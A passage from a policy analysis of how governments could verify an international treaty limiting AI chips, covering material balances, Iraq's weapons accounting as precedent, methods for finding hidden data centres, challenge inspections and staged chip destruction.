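Suppose that other governments have State A's makers' records and put a standard error of 2 per cent on its deliveries, or 22,000 chips, and one of 10,000 chips on its scrapping. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares:

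√(22,000² + 10,000²) ≈ 24,200.

The gap of 60,000 is then about 2.5 standard errors from zero. If State A were honest, estimation errors would produce a gap this large only about once in 150 cases. If the standard error on deliveries is 5 per cent, the combined standard error rises to about 55,900 and the gap is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. An honest state would show a gap this large about one time in seven, so the gap would not prove that State A left chips off its list.

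| Standard error on deliveries | Standard error of the gap | Size of the 60,000 gap | Chance of such a gap if State A is honest | Hidden stock that would very likely show up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14,900 | 4.0 standard errors | 1 in 37,000 | 49,000 |
| 2% | 24,200 | 2.5 | 1 in 150 | 80,000 |
| 5% | 55,900 | 1.1 | 1 in 7 | 184,000 |
| 20% | 220,200 | 0.3 | 2 in 5 | 725,000 |

The last column assumes that the parties want at most a 5 per cent chance of suspecting an honest state and at least a 95 per cent chance of noticing a dishonest one. They can then rely on the balance to detect only hidden stocks of at least 3.3 standard errors. Epoch AI's figures for individual chips typically have errors of about 20 per cent, so a balance drawn from public estimates could miss more than half of State A's chips, which makes the makers' records essential.

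Governments can improve the result without better data by drawing up a separate balance for each model. State A hid only newer chips. If the 40,000 chips it scrapped were all older models, it received 660,000 newer chips and declared 600,000, a gap of 60,000. A 2 per cent error on 660,000 is 13,200. Even with the full 10,000 error for scrapping included, the gap grows from 2.5 to 3.6 standard errors. With a 5 per cent error, it grows from 1.1 to 1.7. This works only if the records show which model each buyer received.

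Inspections also affect the balance. Once inspectors have established that 10,000 of the declared chips are missing, they can count only 990,000 as present, and the gap grows to 70,000, or 2.9 standard errors in the 2 per cent case.

Even strong evidence of a gap only gives other governments a reason to start a physical search. It does not show whether the missing chips still exist, so State A could reply that it destroyed them long ago.

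### Iraq's secret destruction of its weapons

Iraq gave that reply in the 1990s, and it was largely true. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and to give them up under international supervision. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), sent inspectors. Iraq declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and denied having any biological weapons.

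That summer, as inspections proved more intrusive than the Iraqi government had expected, officials secretly destroyed much of what they had left off the list. They blew up missiles and bombs and poured away biological agent with no inspectors present, and they kept few records. In March 1992 Iraq admitted destroying missiles and chemical munitions this way, but it still denied having a biological weapons programme.

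UNSCOM set about checking the story with a material balance. For the Scud-type missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, the commission's account in January 1999 was:

| What happened to the missiles | Number |
|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 |
| Used in tests and development | 69 |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision | 48 |
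| Destroyed by Iraq in secret | 85 |
| Total received | 819 |

Iraq had destroyed 85 missiles in secret. The inspectors dug up the wreckage and could account for 83 of them, so only two of the 819 missiles delivered to Iraq remained in doubt. They could do this because the number delivered was reliably known and large metal parts had survived the explosions.

Biological agents were much harder to account for. UNSCOM learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and Iraq could not show what had become of about 17 tonnes. Faced with this, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. In August, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, it also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it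 all in 1991. UNSCOM calculated that the missing medium would have been enough to make about three times as much.

The balance had exposed a lie, but it could not establish that the weapons were gone. Another gap appeared when an Iraqi air force document indicated that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs on Iran than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, told the Security Council in February 2003, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that nobody could exclude the possibility. President George W. Bush had cited the larger anthrax figure in January as part of the case against Iraq, and the United States and its allies invaded in March.

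The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991. It found no sign that production had resumed and no evidence that Iraq had kept any Scud-type missiles. It judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons too, but could not document all of it. An Iraqi scientist told American investigators that staff had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and were too afraid to admit it. Over the following years, troops found about 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs, all made before 1991. Part of the gap was therefore real weapons that Iraq had lost or abandoned, but there was no hidden arsenal ready for use.

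### Chips reported as already scrapped

State A's 40,000 scrapped chips are more like Iraq's growth medium than its missiles. Inspectors can still recognise a rocket engine after an explosion, but they cannot count chips once a recycler has shredded the circuit boards to recover the metal. State A may therefore be unable to prove its claim even if it is telling the truth about every chip.

Inspectors could subtract only the chips whose destruction has some support, such as a warranty record, a recycler's receipt that lists identity numbers, or remains that someone kept, and report the rest as a range. Accepting claims without evidence would let any state erase its gap by inflating the number, but rejecting them all would also be a mistake, because every honest state has thrown chips away. Suppose State A had a gap of 100,000 chips, claimed to have scrapped them all, and had evidence for 30,000.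 Its unexplained gap would be somewhere between zero and 70,000, and other governments would know that the other 70,000 claimed losses rested only on State A's word.

As soon as negotiations become serious, each government could limit this problem by telling its companies to keep dead chips, or at least the processors with their identity numbers, until inspectors have seen them. MIRI's draft bans unsupervised destruction, but only for the parties and only once the agreement is in force. Chips scrapped in the years before that would remain the least certain entry in the balance, as the weapons Iraq destroyed in the summer of 1991 were in its own.

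## Finding undeclared chips

A material balance may convince other governments that State A left tens of thousands of chips off its list, but it doesn't show where they are. Including the 10,000 chips that State A moved out of a declared site, 70,000 are now outside the places inspectors visit. To find them, other governments first need a reason to suspect a particular place, and then someone has to go inside and look.

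Koopmanschap and Barten consider this search the part of an agreement most likely to fail. If inspectors lose confidence in a monitored site, they can shut it down, and if governments cannot keep track of new chips, they can stop production at the few factories that make them. Neither fallback works for a site nobody has found. But if every new chip goes straight into a monitored site, governments have to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began.

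### Satellite images

Epoch AI maps the world's largest AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company documents. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the sites it has documented hold 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips. That share is a poor guide to what a government could find, because the project looked for only the largest and most visible sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to find, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of computing.

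Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so analysts look for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. A row of tall towers beside a small building is unusual, because 43 per cent of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do.

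| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

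The equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like what a hotel might have on its roof, and everything needed for 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container. Aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images, but they also show only the outside of the building, and a government can refuse to let the aircraft in.

Koopmanschap and Barten support this with results from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier's real limit could be closer to 4,000 chips than to 10,000. Its perfect score on large sites also does not show how many factories and warehouses it would wrongly flag across a whole country.

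Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 rests on this single open-source analysis. They think it shows that detection is possible at that size, but not how small a site searchers could find with more effort. Intelligence agencies may already be able to find smaller sites.

The limit also depends on how efficient the chips are. According to Scher and Thiergart, computing power per watt is growing about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, a 10 MW site could hold around 100,000 H100-equivalents of new chips instead of 10,000. This growth matters less if the agreement keeps new chips out of State A's hidden sites, because the chips the state already has will not become more efficient.

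### Electricity use

An electricity company might notice a data centre because it draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after closing time. Scher and colleagues add that the largest sites need transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. They suggest that governments could share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

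But other customers also draw constant power. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average. If State A put all 70,000 chips in one place, they would draw 70 MW, or about 90 MW by Scher and Thiergart's figures, so the site's electricity bill would look much like that of an ordinary cryptocurrency mine.

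Few enough electricity customers draw 10 MW or more for inspectors to visit them. Scher and colleagues propose such visits, including checks that aluminium smelters have not been turned into data centres. At a threshold of 0.1 MW, the candidates include millions of American businesses. Electricity records also belong to the suspected state or its companies, so foreign governments need that state's cooperation to read them.

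A building that looks ordinary from above may have an unusual electricity bill, and vice versa, so Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using overhead imagery and electricity records together.

### Purchases of cooling and electrical equipment

The builders of a hidden data centre have to buy equipment, hire people and perhaps ask for permits, all of which can leave traces. *AML for AI as a Verification Mechanism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using methods from anti-money-laundering work to find these traces. Its examples include new leases, upgrades to a building's electrical and cooling systems, requests for grid connections, server orders split between several companies, and job advertisements. Baker's hypothetical verification scheme also includes monitoring purchases of data-centre equipment.

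Such records can show that a government's explanation is false. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. It later told the IAEA that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration, and the Syrian agency had cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007. The IAEA cited these inconsistencies in its report on the site.

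Equipment purchases would be most useful for finding sites of 10 MW and above, which need industrial cooling equipment. Purchases for a 100-chip site would be hard to distinguish from a shop replacing its air conditioning. At that size the chips themselves are the most distinctive purchase, so governments would have to rely on chip sales records, which are weakest for small buyers.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

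People can reveal a site of any size. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence work as three separate layers of verification, and satellite images only as a supplement. States could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews quickly because neither needs new technology. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these two methods would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie.

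Article X of MIRI's draft would protect anyone who reports hidden chips or undeclared data centres in good faith, along with their families. It would void confidentiality contracts that prevent such reports, require the parties to offer asylum, and make retaliation a violation of the agreement. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards agreements have no such protection. Their draft does not offer to pay people for reports, because governments may see payment as bribing their citizens to betray them.

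Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, is more favourable to rewards and cites the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also proposes international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge the host country has accepted, because people who run secret projects tend to keep written records.

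Interviews could include the technicians who install cooling systems as well as AI researchers. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. But under MIRI's draft, a researcher's own government may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would reveal a state secret in front of one of its officials.

A technician may also work at an undeclared site without knowing it. If the register is confidential, staff cannot check whether their workplace is on it. The treaty body could solve this by letting anyone ask anonymously whether an address is registered. It would have to refuse to answer for secret military sites, which would leave a gap where other governments have most reason to worry.

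### How earlier omissions came to light

States have left weapons and facilities off their declarations before, and some of these omissions lasted for many years.

| What was missing | How long it stayed hidden | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe | About two years after the INF Treaty's signing | Disclosure as communist rule collapsed |
| Libya's mustard-gas munitions | More than seven years after Libya joined the CWC | Report by the new government |
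| Parts of Syria's chemical weapons programme | Up to 11 years, with some questions still open in 2025 | Inspectors' questions, then a change of government |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | About ten years | Inspections after defeat in war |
| Iran's uranium enrichment | About 18 years | Intelligence tips and a dissident group |
| Syria's nuclear reactor | About six years | Foreign intelligence |

The Soviet Union had supplied its allies with the SS-23s before it signed the INF Treaty, which did not cover those missiles. They became publicly known only in early 1990, when East Germany disclosed that it had some.

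Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent. It was under unusually close scrutiny, because it had recently given up its weapons programmes in a deal with the United States and Britain, and their experts had visited its sites. In late 2011, after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi, the new government reported several hundred undeclared artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012.

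In Syria, inspectors noticed the problem early but could not resolve it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) set up a team in 2014 to examine Syria's 2013 declaration. The team interviewed officials, took samples and compared documents, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration, with additions that included a plant for making the poison ricin. By late 2024 the team had raised 26 issues and settled only seven. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell that December, the new authorities invited inspectors in. In 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 places might have had a role in the chemical weapons programme, and its teams began visiting sites that Syria had never declared.

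Nuclear inspectors have mostly learned of secret sites from governments. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it investigated mainly or entirely because of intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. The agency's ordinary procedures did not first identify the site in any of the four countries. Its own inspections did show that North Korea had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but this did not reveal the location of a secret site.

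This is partly because the IAEA's older agreements covered declared facilities and gave it little power to look elsewhere. After Iraq, the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which lets it visit almost any location in a state that accepts one. Baker knows of no state that has built a secret plant for making nuclear fuel or bomb material while under such a protocol, but few have tested it. Verification is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared activity existed in 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force.

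These cases probably understate how long omissions last, because they exclude omissions that have never been discovered. Discovery also depended heavily on events that a treaty cannot bring about. The SS-23s, Libya's shells and much of Syria's programme came to light because a government fell, and Iraq's programme because Iraq lost a war.

Baker takes some comfort from the nuclear record, because governments discovered the secret programmes, or the states running them gave them up, before any produced a weapon. But building a bomb takes years after the first secret plant opens, while hidden chips are ready to use on the day the treaty takes effect. State A's 70,000 hidden chips could exceed MIRI's training limit within days.

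### Why MIRI and Baker are more hopeful

Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence community would most likely notice a large secret effort. Their ratings of how useful each method is for checking another country show which methods give them this confidence.

| Method | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat | – | – |
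| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
| Sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
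| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat |

They broadly agree with Koopmanschap and Barten about satellites and electricity, but expect records and people to reveal the smaller clusters that those methods miss. They argue that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people, and that governments would sign such a treaty only if the public were already very worried about AI, which would make whistleblowers more likely. This is plausible for an open society but much less certain for a country that punishes the families of defectors, and the public alarm that produced the treaty might fade. Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100-equivalents, half the size the draft would regulate.

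Baker tentatively calls a full verification system for chips "highly reliable", partly because some of its five or more layers of detection would each have at least a 90 per cent chance of exposing a violation. The layers Baker rates this highly would monitor chip production, check for secret chip-making machines, sample declared sites and control disposal. They would probably catch State A's removal of 10,000 chips from a declared site, but they would not help find the 60,000 chips that it received before the treaty and never declared.

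The remaining ways to find those chips are satellites and other remote sensors, purchase monitoring, human sources and challenge inspections. If the first three each have a 50 per cent chance of pointing to a hidden site, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 88 per cent. If each has only a 20 per cent chance, the combined chance falls to 49 per cent. The failures may not be independent, because a government that can keep its staff quiet can probably also control its electricity records.

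Baker was also considering violations that need at least 10,000 chips, a scale at which Koopmanschap and Barten think detection still mostly works. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that verifying rules on AI in data centres looks possible within a few years given serious effort. The optimists and pessimists therefore disagree more about how small a site must be detectable under an agreement than about how well detection works.

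Koopmanschap and Barten's figures are for a site that nobody is trying to hide. If a government did try to hide one, they think a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents could not be ruled out with full confidence, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They describe this as one of the least studied parts of their analysis. Their only firm limit on the size of a hidden site is the number of chips unaccounted for. For State A, a good material balance would set that limit at about 70,000.

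### Challenge inspections

Inspectors have to go inside a suspected site to confirm that it holds undeclared chips. Once they are inside, this is fairly easy because, as Scher and colleagues point out, anyone in a large data centre can immediately tell what it is. Inspectors would not need to see what the chips were computing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the most far-reaching right to demand inspections. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, and that member may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The two sides then negotiate the boundary of the area to be inspected, while the host records vehicles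 leaving it. The host must give access within 108 hours of the team's arrival, and the inspection lasts up to 84 hours. To protect its secrets, the host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many rooms inspectors enter.

As Scher notes, no member has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection, although the convention took effect in 1997. The United States has formally accused several members, including Russia and Iran, of breaking the convention, but it has not requested an inspection of any of them.

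A country may have good reasons not to request an inspection. The request might expose the spy or satellite that prompted it. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because the suspect had cleared the site in the days before they gained access, the suspect could claim vindication. It might also retaliate by asking to inspect a sensitive site in the accuser's country. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, but it retreated in 1991 when its own officials and companies considered what foreign inspectors might see.

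The IAEA has been almost as cautious with its special inspections. Baker says it reserves them for cases with credible evidence of a violation. It did not demand one after Israel bombed the Syrian building in 2007. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

MIRI's draft follows the chemical convention but sets a shorter deadline. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and during that time officials from another party could search people and vehicles leaving it. This makes sense because chips are easier to move than a chemical plant. But every member of the draft's Executive Council would have to agree to an inspection, and the initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical convention, the suspected country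 has no vote, and 31 other members would have to vote against an inspection to stop it.

Even after a veto, the draft lets parties use sanctions and, as a last resort, force if they have credible evidence of a serious violation. But an inspection is useful because it can settle a doubt before anyone considers such steps. Negotiators could instead give each party a yearly quota of inspections that it could use without giving reasons or asking permission. An inspection would then no longer be a public accusation, and governments could protect their sources by also inspecting a few harmless sites. The CFE Treaty's quota of challenge inspections is a precedent, though the host could refuse those and offer assurances instead.

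MIRI's draft limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country. If each tip had a 10 per cent chance of being right, 20 visits would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden site.

### State A's 70,000 chips in one, seven or 700 sites

State A's chances depend heavily on how it divides its chips. Suppose that all 70,000 are newer models worth one H100-equivalent each.

| | One site of 70,000 | Seven sites of 10,000 | 700 sites of 100 |
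|---|---|---|---|
| Power at each site | 70 MW | 10 MW | 0.1 MW |
| Satellite images, if State A hides nothing | Very likely to show it | Likely to show most | No distinctive features |
| Electricity records | Stand out, but resemble other industry | Stand out less | Lost among ordinary businesses |
| Time to visit every site at 20 inspections a year | One visit | Under a year | 35 years |

A single site would be the easiest to find, and one successful inspection would uncover all the undeclared chips. Unless State A had gone to great lengths to hide the site, other governments would probably already have it on a list of large buildings with heavy power use, and would only have to work out what was inside.

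Seven sites are at the limit of what Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable. If searchers had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding each site, they would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one, but less than a 1 per cent chance of finding all seven. On average they would find three or four, leaving State A with about 35,000 hidden chips. If concealment cut the chance to 20 per cent per site, they would still have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding one site would prove a violation, and documents and staff there might lead searchers to the others.

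If State A spread its 70,000 hidden chips across 700 sites, satellites and electricity records would be nearly useless for finding them. Searchers would still have a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one site if each had a one in 1,000 chance of discovery. But one site would hold only 100 chips, which State A could pass off as a company's forgotten cluster. If the chance were one in 100, searchers would find seven sites on average, which would be harder to explain away but would still expose only 1 per cent of the hidden chips.

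Dividing the chips among more sites also means that more people know about them. Suppose that the single site needs 200 staff, the seven sites 280 in total, and the 700 sites 2,100, and that each person has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the violation in a given year. The chance that somebody reports it within a year is 18 per cent for one site, 24 per cent for seven and 88 per cent for 700. These inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that the staff know the chips are undeclared and decide independently whether to report them. Still, it suggests that governments worried about small sites would gain more from protecting and rewarding informants than from buying better satellite images.

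## Choosing which chips to destroy, in what order and at what cost

While other governments look for the chips State A has hidden, they also have to agree with State A on what happens to the 1,000,000 chips it has declared. State A could keep them running under monitoring, switch them off and put them in guarded storage, or destroy them. It could mix these options, for instance by destroying its older chips and running the rest.

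### Monitoring, storage or destruction

Monitoring sacrifices the least, because under MIRI's draft data centres could go on running existing AI models. Scher and colleagues describe this as a compromise between effectiveness and what governments might accept. Gathering chips into declared facilities also leaves harsher measures available. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. According to the notes to the draft on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book about superintelligence, gathered chips would also be easier to destroy if a party kept violating the treaty.

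Monitoring only works if inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be possible in declared facilities, partly because they exclude legacy chips without built-in security. Inspectors would have to monitor those chips through outside measurements such as power use and network traffic, which may not cover every case. This problem affects State A's newer models as well as its older ones, because it received all of them before the agreement took effect and none has the security features the agreement would require. Aarne and Petrie hope that owners could recall some existing chips and retrofit them with security hardware.

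Storage suits chips whose use nobody can verify. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals plan for an eventual end to the limits, because broad restrictions give up some of AI's benefits. When the limits end, stored chips can be used again. Baker raises the idea of keeping chips in storage until they are obsolete, so that a state never has to destroy anything valuable.

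But a commercially obsolete chip may still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued while State A kept its 400,000 older chips in storage for two years, those chips, which equal 100,000 H100s today, could then do training that would take 900,000 H100s now. MIRI expects the chips of countries outside its agreement to break down with use and fall behind newer models, but stored chips do not wear out from use.

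A government can also put stored chips back into use. Chips switched off in their racks could be running again within hours, but chips in a warehouse would first need racks, power and cooling. Epoch AI allows three to six months for installing newly bought chips, which gives a rough idea of how long that would take.

Destruction is the only option that a government cannot reverse. It is also the easiest to verify, because inspectors don't need to know what the chips were computing. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild enough infrastructure to attempt superintelligence if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and their supply chain. That estimate depends heavily on closing the supply chain.

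### How quickly new chips would replace the old ones

Destroying all 400,000 of State A's older chips would remove 40 per cent of the chips on its list, but only about 14 per cent of its declared H100-equivalents (100,000 of 700,000). These chips are the obvious ones to destroy, because their owners would miss them least.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If State A's declared stock were growing at that rate, its deliveries over t years would come to

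700,000 × (3ᵗ − 1) H100-equivalents.

They would reach 100,000 when 3ᵗ = 8/7, after 0.12 years, or 44 days. New chips would replace half of State A's declared computing power in about 135 days and all of it in less than eight months.

While factories keep producing chips, destroying existing ones causes a delay of weeks or months. The short delay also weakens the objection that destruction would waste valuable civilian computing. If State A destroyed its older chips, its companies would lose about six weeks of growth. If production stopped, both the gain in security and the economic loss would last much longer.

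*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how new chips affect a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months behind the other. If the country behind secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it resumes after one year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because both countries have kept adding chips. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months, slightly faster than it grew in 2025.

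In Gan's example, the pause remains worthwhile for both countries until about month 19. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than a country gains from the agreement. Because the stock doubles every six months, destroying half the chips at the start would keep the pause worthwhile for six more months, until month 25. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep it worthwhile until month 32. The model therefore supports MIRI's preference for monitoring, though its values for winning or avoiding a race are only illustrative.

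Governments could also stop production, since so few factories make advanced chips. MIRI's draft would halt production only at plants that inspectors cannot track, and new chips from other plants would go straight into monitored facilities. The essay *systematically dismantle the ai compute* calls for taking apart the whole supply chain. It argues that TSMC's employees hold its knowledge as a team, not individually, which suggests that TSMC would be hard to recreate once dissolved.

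*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, argues for limiting chips early. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while their stocks of chips kept growing. Forethought calculates that the stock would grow about a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then collapsed, AI systems could improve themselves roughly 25 times faster than if nobody had added chips. Governments could add chips later if a limit proved too strict, but would find it much harder to destroy data centres that had become very valuable.

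### How three treaties staged their cuts

The parties to earlier treaties destroyed their weapons in stages, so that no country would be vulnerable partway through. The INF Treaty allowed 18 months for destroying shorter-range missiles and three years for longer-range ones. Deployed shorter-range missiles had to leave their bases for elimination sites within 90 days, so they were out of service long before they had to be destroyed. After 29 months, each side could keep longer-range missiles carrying at most 200 warheads. This interim limit was the same for both sides, although the Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy.

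The CFE Treaty required each state to complete 25 per cent of its cuts within 16 months, 60 per cent within 28 months and all of them within 40 months. States chose which individual items to give up. NATO armies with too many modern tanks passed some to allies, which destroyed their own older tanks instead, so the alliance met its limits and ended up with better equipment.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gave members ten years to destroy their stocks of the most dangerous agents. They had to destroy 1 per cent within three years of the convention's start, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and the rest by 2007. Under the convention's principle of "levelling out", members' stocks should become more equal as they shrink.

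Russia reached the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1 per cent destruction target three years late. Both Russia and the United States received the longest extension the convention allows, to 2012, and missed that deadline as well. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In the mid-1980s the US Army expected its programme to cost less than $2 billion, but it cost about $40 billion. Much of the delay came from safety problems and opposition to incinerators near people's homes. In 2011 the other members let both countries continue, with extra reporting but no penalty.

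Shredding a circuit board is far simpler than burning nerve agent, so chip owners would have fewer legitimate reasons for delay. A chip treaty could therefore be stricter about deadlines, for example by requiring a state that missed one to switch off the overdue chips until it had destroyed them.

Destroying chips in stages limits the damage if one party stops. Under a schedule like that of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, if State A quit after the first stage, its rivals would have made only a quarter of their own cuts. Early stages also give inspectors practice before more is at stake. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

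### A schedule for State A

If State A agreed to halve its declared computing power, from 700,000 to 350,000 H100-equivalents, in the CFE's three stages, it would probably destroy its older chips first.

| Stage | Total destroyed so far, in H100-equivalents | Older chips destroyed | Newer chips destroyed | Left on the list, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (25%) | 87,500 | 350,000 | 0 | 612,500 |
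| Second (60%) | 210,000 | 400,000 | 110,000 | 490,000 |
| Third (100%) | 350,000 | 400,000 | 250,000 | 350,000 |

State A could complete the first stage without destroying any newer chips. This seems acceptable for a trial run, because inspectors would still have to check 350,000 chips and State A would lose little if the agreement collapsed. The parties could then prioritize newer chips at small, scattered sites, which are the most expensive to monitor. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, left navies no such choice, because it named the ships each had to scrap.

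The CFE's deadlines would be far too slow for chips. If State A kept tripling its stock every year, it would receive about 2.3 million H100-equivalents in the 16 months before the first deadline, roughly 27 times what it had to destroy. The parties would have to freeze deliveries first, or count every new chip against the limit.

State A could combine storage with destruction, on the model of the INF Treaty's rule for deployed missiles. It could take all 650,000 chips due for destruction out of service within 90 days, put them under guard, and destroy them in stages. Its rivals would get most of the security benefit immediately, and if another party broke the agreement early, State A could still recover the chips it had not destroyed. Guarding chips for a few months is also much easier than guarding them until they become obsolete.

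### Paying the owners

Companies own most accelerators, so a government that ordered them destroyed would probably have to compensate the owners. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, State A would pay roughly $3.1 billion for its older chips, $10.9 billion for half of its declared computing power and $21.7 billion for all of it. These figures are probably too high, because used chips cost less than new ones and prices for computing power are falling quickly. But they leave out the income that owners would have earned from the chips, although owners could put new chips in the same buildings if the treaty allowed it.

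Someone also has to pay for the destruction and its inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state normally pays for destroying its own weapons and for the inspectors who watch. That is reasonable for a country that chose to build an arsenal, but a poorer country with a few university clusters might stay out because of it. MIRI suggests that the coalition it proposes could offer members access to its monitored computing centres, with technical help and cost-sharing for lower-income countries. A university that lost its chips could then continue its research at those centres.

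### Unequal burdens on the United States and China

The same rule would affect the two leading countries very differently. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while all Chinese companies together owned 1.12 million. Under an equal ceiling set at China's level, the five American companies would have to destroy about 92 per cent of their chips, and China would not have to destroy any. If both countries halved their stocks, the American companies would still have almost 13 times as much computing power as the Chinese companies.

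The United States and China each have reasons beyond pride to resist one of these rules. In Gan's model, a country six months behind catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it has as many chips as the leader, and deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States could therefore argue that an equal ceiling would make the agreement harder to enforce. China could reply that halving both stocks would preserve American dominance.

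Under Plan A, by Forethought's account, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20 per cent. The United States would also hold 80 per cent of the chips in cold storage and China 8 per cent, in proportion to their holdings before the deal. If the two sides destroyed each other's working data centres after a violation, the United States would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much. A treaty that allows storage should therefore count stored chips when it sets each country's limit.

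The Washington Naval Treaty fixed the ratio of American, British and Japanese battleships at five to five to three. It held for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented their smaller share, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. A chip treaty might last longer if the ratio changed on agreed dates, in line with the convention's levelling-out principle.

### Breakout with hidden chips

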